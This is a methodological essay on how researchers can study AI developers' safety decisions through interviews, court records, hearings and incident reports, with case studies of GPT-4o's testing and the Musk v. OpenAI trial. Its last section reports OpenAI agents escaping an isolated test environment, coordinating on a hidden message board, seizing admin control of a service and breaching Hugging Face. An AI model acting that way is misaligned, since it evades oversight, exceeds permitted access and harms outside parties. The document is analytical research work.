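Job titles are a poor guide to who mattered in a decision. *Methodological approaches for interviewing elites* (Harvey, 2010), which draws on interviews with more than a hundred chief executives, vice-presidents and directors, points out that a senior vice-president's job may be very different from one company to another. A researcher can instead list the roles people played in the decision, and should try to interview at least one person in each. For a policy revision, someone proposed the change, someone drafted it, someone supplied test results, a lawyer probably read it, and a person or committee approved it. Other people had to carry it out, or argued against it and lost. The people who lost are worth particular effort to find, because the company has little reason to publish their arguments.

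Well-informed outsiders can help identify which insiders to interview. *In-Depth Interviewing with Healthcare Corporate Elites* (Goldman and Swayze, 2012) describes how Goldman did this for a study of how executives learn to think strategically. She wrote a definition of a strategic thinker and asked consultants and leaders of an industry association to name two or three people who fitted it. They named 36, all chief executives, although the definition did not mention rank. These may have been the best strategic thinkers in American healthcare, but people also tend to credit whoever is in charge. A researcher who asks "Who shaped this revision?" should expect the same bias, and should also ask who wrote the first draft.

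Interviewees can also suggest colleagues to interview. Harvey notes that many North American universities require the interviewee to get a colleague's permission before passing on their name. This protects the colleague, but it also means the colleague learns who has been talking to the researcher. At a company where people are nervous about such conversations, it may be safer for the researcher to find the next interviewee independently.

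### Asking about events

A good interview guide follows a timeline of events, which the researcher draws up before the first interview from policy versions, announcements and news reports. The questions take the events in order, for example "When did you first see a draft without the promise to pause?", "Who was at the meeting where you discussed it?" and "What did you do the next day?" Questions about reasons come last, because someone who has just explained why a decision was right will probably remember the events in a way that fits that explanation.

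Broad questions about safety are risky because people mean different things by the word. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), an interview and survey study of people who build software on top of AI models, the interviewers began by asking participants what they thought about "AI safety". Participants took the term to mean particular engineering failures in their own products. That suited the study, but a researcher interested in one clause of a safety policy should ask what the interviewee remembers of it and then show them the text, since reading it first may change what they recall.

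For every important claim, the interviewer should ask "How do you know?" and record whether the person took part in the events, heard about them from someone who did, or heard an office rumor. Only a participant's account counts as evidence of what happened, but second-hand accounts can help the interviewer find a participant.

Published testimony also needs to be checked against what the speaker could have observed. The Post's report on GPT-4o quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who said he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests that spring, so he could not have watched them as an employee. His remark may still be good evidence about earlier launches.

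One interview is often not enough. Goldman interviewed each chief executive three times, for 90 minutes each and about a week apart. The first interview covered the context of the person's experience, the second reconstructed it in detail, and the third dealt with what it meant to them. A researcher studying a policy revision could use the gap before the third interview to compare the account with documents, then ask about any discrepancy. But the gap also gives interviewees time to consult colleagues or a lawyer. If an account changes, the researcher should keep both versions and ask what prompted the change, since the interviewee may simply have found an old calendar entry.

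Executives may refuse a long interview. Some of the chief executives Goldman approached thought the request ridiculous, and others offered ten minutes on the phone. With only ten minutes, it makes sense to ask about one meeting that no other willing interviewee attended.

### Deciding when to stop

Interviewers often stop at "saturation", the point where new interviews produce no new themes. This works reasonably well for studying a culture but can mislead a researcher studying a decision. Three people who attended the same briefing will give the same explanation, and the researcher may conclude there is nothing left to learn.

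A stricter rule is to write down in advance what the study has to establish, such as who proposed the change, what the alternatives were, who objected and who approved it. The researcher stops once each point has two first-hand accounts from people with different interests and the last few interviews have changed neither the timeline nor the list of possible explanations. If only six people attended the deciding meeting, the researcher should try to interview all six. The write-up should describe any point that still has one account or none as unresolved.

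If insiders decide independently what to say, silence from several of them is stronger evidence that nobody objected than silence from one. Suppose that anyone who witnessed an objection would mention it half the time. The chance that three witnesses would all leave it out is 0.5³, or about 13 per cent, and for five witnesses it is about 3 per cent. But if the company's lawyers have given all five the same warning, their silence is little more evidence than one person's.

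### Six distortions and how to check for them

People who know how a decision turned out tend to remember having expected it. After a serious incident, a tester may sincerely recall warning of that exact danger when the actual warning was vaguer or about something else. Interviewers can check the memory against anything the tester wrote at the time, even a message to a friend. They can also ask what else the tester was worried about then, because someone who remembers only the fear that came true is probably remembering selectively.

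Loyalty is harder to detect because loyal employees may say nothing false, but leave out internal disagreement or describe a weakened commitment as a clarification. Asking "Do you agree with the revision?" invites such answers. "What was the best argument against it?" is easier for a loyal employee to answer because they can report a colleague's view without endorsing it. The researcher can then ask the colleague about that argument.

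A grievance gives an insider a motive to exaggerate, but the problem they describe may have caused the grievance. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The state of the company's safety work may be what made him unhappy, so his unhappiness is not enough reason to discount his claim. The researcher should separate Leike's judgement from any event he reports, look for a witness to the same event who has no grievance, and find out what Leike was saying before he fell out with the company.

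Financial interests can bias interviewees for or against a developer. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in January 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025, so an employee who held shares throughout had a growing reason to protect its reputation. A former employee who works for a competitor, or is suing, may gain from damaging it. The researcher should ask every interviewee the same short questions about shares, current employer and lawsuits, and give more weight to claims that people with opposite stakes agree on or that go against the speaker's own interest.

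Executives are the most likely to give rehearsed answers. Harvey says that senior managers get extensive training in how to talk about their organisations, which makes their personal views hard to obtain. Researchers can compare the transcript with the company's announcement and, if the executive repeats its phrases, count the two as one source. Questions about specific dates also help, because few people have rehearsed what happened on a particular day. Changing the location might help too, as Harvey warns that the setting can affect what people disclose. He found that younger interviewees suggested bars and older ones meeting rooms.

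Former employees are easier to reach than current ones, so they tend to be over-represented. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, said that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained (Fortune, 2024). Suppose, purely for illustration, that 12 of the 14 who left thought the company's testing too hasty, and that 4 of the 16 who stayed agreed. A researcher who interviewed only the leavers would find 86 per cent critical, compared with 53 per cent of the whole group. Researchers can check for this bias by listing everyone who held a relevant role on the day of the decision and reporting separately how many stayers and leavers answered. People who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move to another city, are especially useful to interview.

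Kokotajlo also said that people were "individually giving up". He knows his own reasons for leaving first-hand, but his explanation for a dozen other departures is second-hand, and his count of departures includes months after he left.

### When removing a name is not enough

If six people attended a meeting about a policy change, two of them from a safety team, and the interviewer quotes "a safety researcher who attended", the company can narrow the source to two people. If the quotation also reveals that the speaker opposed the change, and only one of the two did, the company can identify the speaker.

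A few details can be enough to identify an anonymous source. The Post reported that the anonymous company representative was a man on the preparedness team who had discussed the timing with the chief technology officer in April, so his colleagues could surely tell who he was. This probably did him no harm, since he was defending the company, but the same description would have exposed a critic.

The researcher should therefore judge anonymity by what colleagues know, which is much more than an ordinary reader does. Several precautions help:

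- Describe the source as a member of a larger group, such as "a person familiar with the revision".
- Leave out any detail that only one person could have known, even if it is the best detail in the interview.
- Use the interview to find a document or a second witness, and cite that instead.
- Delay publication until more people have seen the same material or the source has left.
- Let interviewees read their own passages and point out anything that identifies them, without giving them a veto over the findings.

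Practical habits matter as much as wording in protecting interviewees. Interviewees should never use a company laptop, phone or account to arrange a meeting. The researcher should keep names apart from transcripts and avoid recording if notes will do. A court may order a researcher to hand over notes, and this risk is growing with the number of lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints against the company in two days of October. A researcher who promises absolute confidentiality may be unable to keep the promise, so the consent form should state the limits of confidentiality.

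Vague attribution makes testimony harder to judge because readers can't tell whether "a person familiar with the revision" wrote it or overheard two colleagues discussing it. Researchers can keep a private log of how each source knew each fact. A second researcher, bound by the same promise of confidentiality, can then check the published claims against the log and say publicly whether they match.

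### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law

A confidentiality agreement forbids sharing a company's private information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even when the facts are already public. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can say that a published policy revision was a mistake. If they are bound by a non-disparagement agreement, they may have to decline to comment, and researchers can mistake their silence for approval.

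Non-disparagement agreements can distort a whole sample. In 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to OpenAI, citing a Vox report on exit agreements that linked departing employees' vested shares to non-disparagement terms. Under such terms, the people who can speak freely are those who refused to sign, possibly at great financial cost, and they are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI had said before the senators wrote that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). It then told the senators that employees had ways to raise safety concerns, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports. A researcher cannot learn from either statement what a particular person signed. Interviewers should therefore first ask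 whether anything limits what the person can discuss. If so, the person should see their own lawyer before the interview continues.

Whistleblower law overrides some of these agreements, but mostly for reports to officials. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting, or retaliate against them for reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. Those rules require a large developer to comply with its own safety policy, so these employees can report a suspected breach of that policy.

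The law also limits who may receive the report: the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Academic researchers and journalists aren't on the list. An engineer who tells a sociologist about a skipped test therefore gets no protection from this provision, even if it would have covered the same report to the Attorney General. A sales employee may not qualify at all, and a former employee would need legal advice.

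Other laws also give insiders little protection when they talk to researchers. US securities rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Lines complaint cites a Post report that OpenAI employees had complained to the commission about being barred from airing safety risks. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, extends to former workers but protects disclosure to the public only in limited circumstances. Researchers should never tell interviewees that whistleblower law protects them for talking to a researcher.

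SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An interviewer could ask a company how many reports the channel received in a year and whether any led to a change in the safety policy, both of which the company can answer without exposing anyone.

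### What earlier interview studies covered

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known interview study of this kind of work, predates the safety policies. It covers staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They described decoupling, in which policies, practices and outcomes do not match. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, they couldn't easily express ethics in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised problems took a personal risk. Safety staff at frontier developers may well face the same problems, but a formal policy with thresholds and a named approver could give them more power than ethics staff had in 2023.

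*Big Picture AI Safety*, which is more recent and closer to the subject, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes the safety community had made. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up version of current language models, and four leaned against this view. The author warns that the rest did not necessarily reject either position, because the questions changed over time and not every topic came up in every interview. Reliable counts of interviewees' views require asking everyone the same core questions.

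The sample also included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that several respondents criticised. The author had approached some of its members, but none was available. The project is useful for understanding a community's beliefs, including the belief that its support for leading AI companies had fuelled a race, but it was not designed to show how a company made a decision.

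A single search of the preprint server arXiv for interview studies of how frontier developers write their safety policies found nothing closer than the study of downstream developers. One query can't establish that none exists. A thorough search would also cover sociology and management journals, doctoral theses and ethnographies, and would use the different names companies give their policies. Until someone finds or carries out such a study, much of the available testimony will come from journalists, whose notes other researchers can't inspect.

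### The dispute over GPT-4o's safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published the previous December. In July the Post reported, citing three anonymous people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

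OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The anonymous representative of the preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the evaluations, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held practice runs beforehand and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results. He added that this was "just not the best way to do it".

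The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested, since both describe a week of testing on a tight schedule. The representative's admission is credible because it reflected badly on the company. The Post's report that employees had expected the model to pass is also credible, because it weakens the critics' case. The two sides disagree about whether a week was enough and whether the leaders would have accepted a bad result.

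Some of the apparent conflict comes from confusing two kinds of testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers probed versions of the model from early March to late June, looking for new kinds of problems. The disputed week was for the Preparedness Framework's evaluations, which measure specified dangerous abilities against thresholds. OpenAI could have done months of the first and a week of the second, and neither can replace the other.

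OpenAI's own descriptions can mislead here too. In a submission published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says the outside testers had access "for several months before deployment". Early March to 13 May is little more than two months, although OpenAI may have been counting to the later release of features it held back in May.

The system card also reports that GPT-4o scored low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in persuasion. The framework allowed release at medium or below. These scores fit the employees' expectation that the model would pass, but they can't show that the tests were thorough, because they came from the same disputed process.

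| Claim | Who makes it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluations took one week, on a tight schedule | Both sides | Already agreed |
| OpenAI sent party invitations before testing began | The Post's report; OpenAI's quoted replies do not address it | The invitation and the first test log |
| Staff complained about the time allowed | The Post's report | Messages from April and May 2024 |
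| One week was enough | OpenAI's representative | The test plan, compared with the tests completed |
| Leaders had agreed to a fallback version | OpenAI's representative | A written record from April; the other people at the meeting |
| Sam Altman personally overruled the safety team | Plaintiffs in later lawsuits | Emails; accounts from the people he overruled |

The last claim does not appear in the Post's report, and the story has changed in other ways in retelling. The Lines complaint attributes the party remark to "one OpenAI employee", and Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states that an employee "later admitted" it. The Post identified the speaker only as a person familiar with the matter, though the word "we" suggests an insider. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 also makes the one-week claim, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims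 from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026). In October eight more states accused OpenAI of insufficient safety testing, in complaints that share lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix found, large identical passages. Unless the plaintiffs have evidence of their own, these documents add no witnesses to the Post's three.

The Lines complaint also misattributes a quotation. Citing a Financial Times report of April 2025, it says that a tester involved in GPT-4o called the shortened testing "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". But Windows Central, summarising the same report, attributes these words to someone familiar with the testing of o3, a later model. The complaint contrasts GPT-4o's single week of testing with more than six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025) also gives six months for GPT-4, but GPT-4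 came out before the Preparedness Framework existed, so the six months must have covered other kinds of test. A researcher who traced each quotation to its first appearance would quickly catch errors like these.

The lawsuits mostly concern harm to individual users, including their mental health, while the disputed week of testing concerned catastrophic risks. In another case, OpenAI told a court that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether a week was long enough to test if the model could help with biological weapons.

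The lawsuits may yet reveal the test plan and the logs. Interviews could help establish whether a week was enough. The researcher would need to ask the testers separately which tests they would have run with another week, and ask members of the Safety Advisory Group how many hours they had with the results. If several testers independently named the same missing test, OpenAI's claim that a week was sufficient would be doubtful. If none could name one, their complaint would look more like an objection to how the company had treated its new procedure. That objection would still matter for later models, because fewer people might expect those models to pass.

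## Records opened by courts, inquiries, leaks and incidents

An email that an engineer sends a colleague on the day of a decision is usually better evidence than anything either of them says about it later. The engineer doesn't yet know how the decision will turn out, and the colleague would probably notice a false statement about the test results. The email also has a date and a list of recipients, so a researcher can work out who knew what and when, which even honest people struggle to recall in an interview. Outsiders rarely see such records except after a lawsuit, an official inquiry, a leak or an accident.

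Lawsuits against cigarette companies produced the best-known archive of this kind. Under a 1998 settlement with US states, the companies had to publish internal documents they had handed over in court, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps millions of them in a searchable library. Researchers can search that library to answer their own questions, but with most records of this kind they see only the documents that someone else selected for a different purpose.

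During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. Most of these stay confidential, and the lawyers show the court the ones that help their client. Leakers take the documents that alarmed them, or whichever ones they could reach. Thirty worried messages about a safety test might be all the messages anyone sent about it, or thirty out of three thousand. Accidents skew the sample in another way, because companies have to explain the decisions that ended badly but seldom have to explain similar ones that did no harm.

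Staff who expect outsiders to read their messages also write less down. In an antitrust ruling of August 2024, the US judge Amit Mehta criticised the lengths to which Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had set employees' chats to delete after a day by default, and had trained staff to copy in lawyers so that the company could claim legal privilege. The case concerned Google's search business, but Google DeepMind belongs to the same corporate group. Few written records of a safety decision could therefore mean that nobody objected, or that staff objected by phone instead of in writing.

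Researchers can reduce these problems by reading both sides' exhibits and by looking for complete series, such as all the minutes of one committee between two dates. A complete series includes the routine meetings, which help researchers judge whether a striking one was unusual.

### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how much difference a full record can make. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then overrode the engineers and recommended launching.

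After a presidential commission investigated, many people concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan, a sociologist who had studied corporate crime, started from the same hypothesis, expecting to find that competition and tight budgets had led managers to calculate that breaking the rules was worth the risk.

The commission's work left more than 122,000 pages of documents in the US National Archives, along with transcripts of interviews that government investigators had conducted with about 160 people, many of whom never testified in public. Vaughan also conducted her own interviews. She called her method historical ethnography, which means using documents written before an event to reconstruct how the people involved understood their work at the time.

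Vaughan had to learn the engineers' technical language and NASA's rules, then follow the history of the booster joint forwards from the 1970s. This let her see each problem as the engineers had met it, among many other problems with the shuttle and often followed by a successful flight, whereas someone working backwards from the accident would see every memo about an O-ring as an ignored warning.

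Vaughan first found evidence against her hypothesis in NASA's use of waivers. The commission had criticised NASA managers for repeatedly waiving a launch restriction that they had imposed because of the O-rings, and Vaughan took this for rule-breaking. When she studied NASA's procedures, she found that the managers had followed the rules, which allowed a waiver if staff analysed the problem, justified flying with it and obtained signatures. Staff did this for many other parts of the shuttle.

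The history of the joint further weakened the hypothesis. Engineers first found O-ring damage after a flight in 1981. When they found more on later flights, they studied it, decided the joint would still seal, and came to treat that amount of damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this gradual process the normalization of deviance. The Thiokol engineers who objected in January 1986 had taken part in it, and the company had recommended every earlier launch.

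Even on the evening before the launch, according to Vaughan, people largely kept to NASA's usual standards for technical arguments. The engineers had to back their recommendation with data, but their data were mixed because hot gas had leaked past O-rings on a flight at 53°F and on another at 75°F. She concluded that the managers had conformed to the rules and culture around them and made a disastrous mistake, so replacing them with more law-abiding managers would not have solved the problem.

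Part of her explanation was structural secrecy, her term for how the division of labour keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole, even when no one means to hide anything. Before each launch, engineers presented their findings at a series of increasingly senior reviews and shortened them for each one, so the top officials heard very little about a problem that had taken weeks to analyse. NASA's safety staff depended on the people they oversaw for information. The last discussion was a telephone conference among 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's group left the line for about half an hour, then came back and recommended launching. People at NASA couldn't see that some engineers in Thiokol's room still objected.

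Vaughan's archive was also biased. Much of it was formal engineering paperwork, and even someone under schedule pressure would have filled it in using the language of acceptable risk. The investigators' interviews help with this, but the interviewees had reputations to protect. Roger Boisjoly, the best-known of the engineers who objected, continued to blame the managers who overruled him.

A researcher studying a safety policy could easily repeat her mistake about waivers. A leaked message showing that OpenAI's leaders approved a model without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group would look like a breach, although the Preparedness Framework allows this. To judge whether the approval was an abuse or routine, a researcher would want the review records for every model, including those that passed without argument. No court or inquiry has yet opened such a complete set of records at a frontier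 AI developer.

### Comparing what a company wrote for different readers

A researcher with a smaller collection of internal documents can still check whether a company told the public what its staff believed. In 2015, journalists used old Exxon documents to report that the company's scientists had understood global warming while the company cast doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking and invited people to read the documents themselves. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017).

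"Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)" covers 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces). It codes each document's position on the same questions, such as whether climate change is real and caused by people. Among documents that took a position on this, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that it is. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

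The peer-reviewed papers provide a check on the leaked documents. Journalists might have picked out the most damaging internal documents, but they had no say in what the company's scientists published. The papers and the internal documents gave almost the same result, so the contrast with the advertorials doesn't depend on the leaked material. The papers also show that the company shared its scientists' views openly with journal readers while telling newspaper readers something different.

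ExxonMobil objected in a critique it commissioned from Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, and in a comment in the same journal. It argued, among other things, that the sample of advertorials was selective and that the study had treated two companies as one. The second point is serious because Exxon and Mobil did not merge until 1999. Most of the earlier advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal documents came mainly from Exxon, so the gap between them might have reflected a disagreement between two companies.

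In 2020, Supran and Oreskes answered the objection by examining more documents and looking at the companies separately. They reported that Mobil, like Exxon, had done mainstream climate research before the merger, while its advertorials challenged the science. They also reported that Exxon, like Mobil, had expressed doubt in public, and that the merged company had continued to do so. This is a good reply because it tests the objection, though it would have been better to separate the companies from the start.

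In a similar study of an AI developer, researchers could take one question, such as whether a model had come close to a capability threshold, and compare the answers in test reports, internal memos, published model cards and evidence to legislators. They would have to compare documents about the same version of the model, because a memo about an early version and a model card for the final one may differ without any dishonesty. They might also face the Exxon and Mobil problem, since xAI is now part of SpaceX, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* notes.

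### Musk v. OpenAI

The largest public set of internal records from a frontier AI developer probably comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk sued in 2024, accusing the company, two of its leaders and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, it produced hundreds of exhibits and 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses.

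*Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set the rules for what became public. Lawyers had to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. They could use only documents on lists they had already submitted, and the judge told the parties to negotiate over sealing Microsoft's proprietary documents. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their case, and Microsoft had eight. The public record therefore consists mainly of what three legal teams chose to use in 56 hours. Researchers should save the exhibit lists as well as the exhibits, because the lists may identify documents that the jury never saw.

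The judge also kept witnesses out of the courtroom until they had testified. This makes agreement between two witnesses slightly better evidence, although they could still have read about each other's testimony in the news.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their advisory finding and dismissed the claims. Under the instructions on the verdict form, jurors who found the claims late did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so researchers cannot cite the verdict as proof that a witness was right or wrong.

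Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, describes where the case stood in August. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the court had not granted one and he had not appealed. Competition-law claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. If the case goes on, the competition claims could bring out more documents, which would mostly concern investment, licensing and computing power, but a settlement might keep them private.

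Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, gave testimony about how the company enforced its safety rules. She said Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Her account shows that OpenAI had a review board for new models and that a business partner could deploy a model before the board evaluated it.

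The episode doesn't show a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had told the *New York Times* in 2024 that it happened in 2022, a year before OpenAI published the framework. A researcher could still use the episode to study why OpenAI later wrote its rules as it did, by checking whether people who drafted the framework mentioned it at the time.

Other evidence from the trial is more vivid but less relevant. In recorded testimony, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said that chief executive Sam Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others. One exhibit, which inspired countless memes according to Fortune (2026), was a text exchange from the days in 2023 when the board had removed Altman. He asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange is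 genuine but does not concern safety policy.

The lawyers had no reason to reconstruct how OpenAI made safety decisions. On the day Campbell testified, the jury also heard from a board member who had voted to fire Altman and an expert on non-profit governance, and Piedmont Exedra reports that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. A message in which Altman told a colleague to wait for the safety board would not have helped them. OpenAI's lawyers might have wanted it, but only if it helped with the claims before the court.

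### Hearings, filings and complaints

Legislators can ask about matters that no lawsuit covers. In September 2024, former OpenAI engineer William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. This is a first-hand claim about how OpenAI protected its model weights, but Saunders left two months after the first Preparedness Framework came out, so most of those periods probably predate the policy.

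Company witnesses at hearings usually have a prepared statement and only a few minutes per question, so written follow-up questions can be more useful than the spoken exchange. Australian parliamentary committees let witnesses take a question "on notice" and answer it later in writing, and they ordinarily publish the replies along with submissions and transcripts. For hearings like those in the Australian inquiry of October 2026, these replies are a good place for a researcher to start. Lawyers may have polished them, but a written answer about who approved a change, and on what date, is hard to retract. Replies that give only a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously are not evidence about its policy.

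OpenAI's non-profit parent has to file a public tax return every year that lists its directors and states its mission. The returns help researchers identify who was on the board that oversees the company's safety committee at the time of a decision. They contain no information on thresholds or evaluations.

Changes in a tax return can also mislead. OpenAI's return for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and its return for 2024 left out "safely". The newer wording closely matches the mission in the charter that OpenAI published in 2018, so someone may have changed the form only to match the charter, even though the omission looks like a quiet retreat from safety. A researcher would need the correspondence between the company and whoever prepared the return to know.

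Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are publicly traded, so they must file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers can compare the risk section of these reports from year to year, as they would a safety policy. Lawyers write this section to protect the company from investors' claims, so they tend to list every danger they can think of. A new sentence about AI may show that the company now sees a legal risk, but it is poor evidence that engineers have found a new danger or changed a test.

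Whistleblower complaints contain more detail, but the commission keeps them confidential. The public knows of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements because the *Washington Post* obtained a letter about it. Such agreements matter for enforcing a safety policy, but the complaint is not evidence that anyone had breached a safety policy. A complaint also gives only one side's account, and the company's reply usually stays private. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of reports that employees make under SB 53. These could show how often employees report problems, but they probably won't identify the companies.

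### Two reports on the Hugging Face breach

Incidents sometimes lead a company to describe routines it would not otherwise discuss. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

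The longer report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is a joint study. It should count as one source, because the version on METR's site describes the Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, as contracting with METR. The two reports are also less independent of each other than they look. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report, though Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

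| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Late April to late July, plus plans | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all data from 7 July onwards |
| What they could see | Its own alerts, logs, training records and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and other data on request; nine researchers interviewed in some depth |
| Time | About five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach | Six days on the premises |
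| Control over the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact any information that was not public |
| Decisions before the breach | Several, with dates but no names | Outside the agreed questions |
| Changes afterwards | A four-part plan | Outside the agreed questions |

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors they were slow to catch, and that they cannot rule out deception. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

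For OpenAI's decisions, then, a researcher has only OpenAI's account. It includes these events:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders investigated an alert and traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
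- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took it offline.
- On 7 July, after repairs, the hacking tests resumed. The breach of Hugging Face followed on 11 July.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement and told Hugging Face. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

OpenAI also states that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Yet its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen activity on it a month earlier. By this account, some people in the company knew about the board for weeks while the leaders who might have acted on it did not.

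This looks much like structural secrecy, but other explanations are possible. The claim that leaders did not know comes from the company they run, and it is more flattering than the alternative, that they knew and carried on. OpenAI had also hired outside lawyers to help with the response, and experts to assist those lawyers, so much of the underlying material may be legally privileged.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the staff on call in June had seen the signal and judged that the test could continue. Whether that was careless depends on what else they were seeing. If hacking tests set off similar alerts every week and the others proved harmless, the decision might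 have seemed as routine as a little O-ring damage had seemed at Thiokol. A researcher would need the whole alert log for June to check this.

Three more records would help a great deal: whatever the team wrote in May, the on-call notes of 27 June, and the approval to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI's report ends with a table of events, many of them agents' actions timed to the minute, but it omits the advice of 27 June and the decision to resume. These omissions are not necessarily evasive, because the table is meant to cover technical events. Wijk and colleagues examined a period that includes both dates, but their questions did not cover the advice or the decision.

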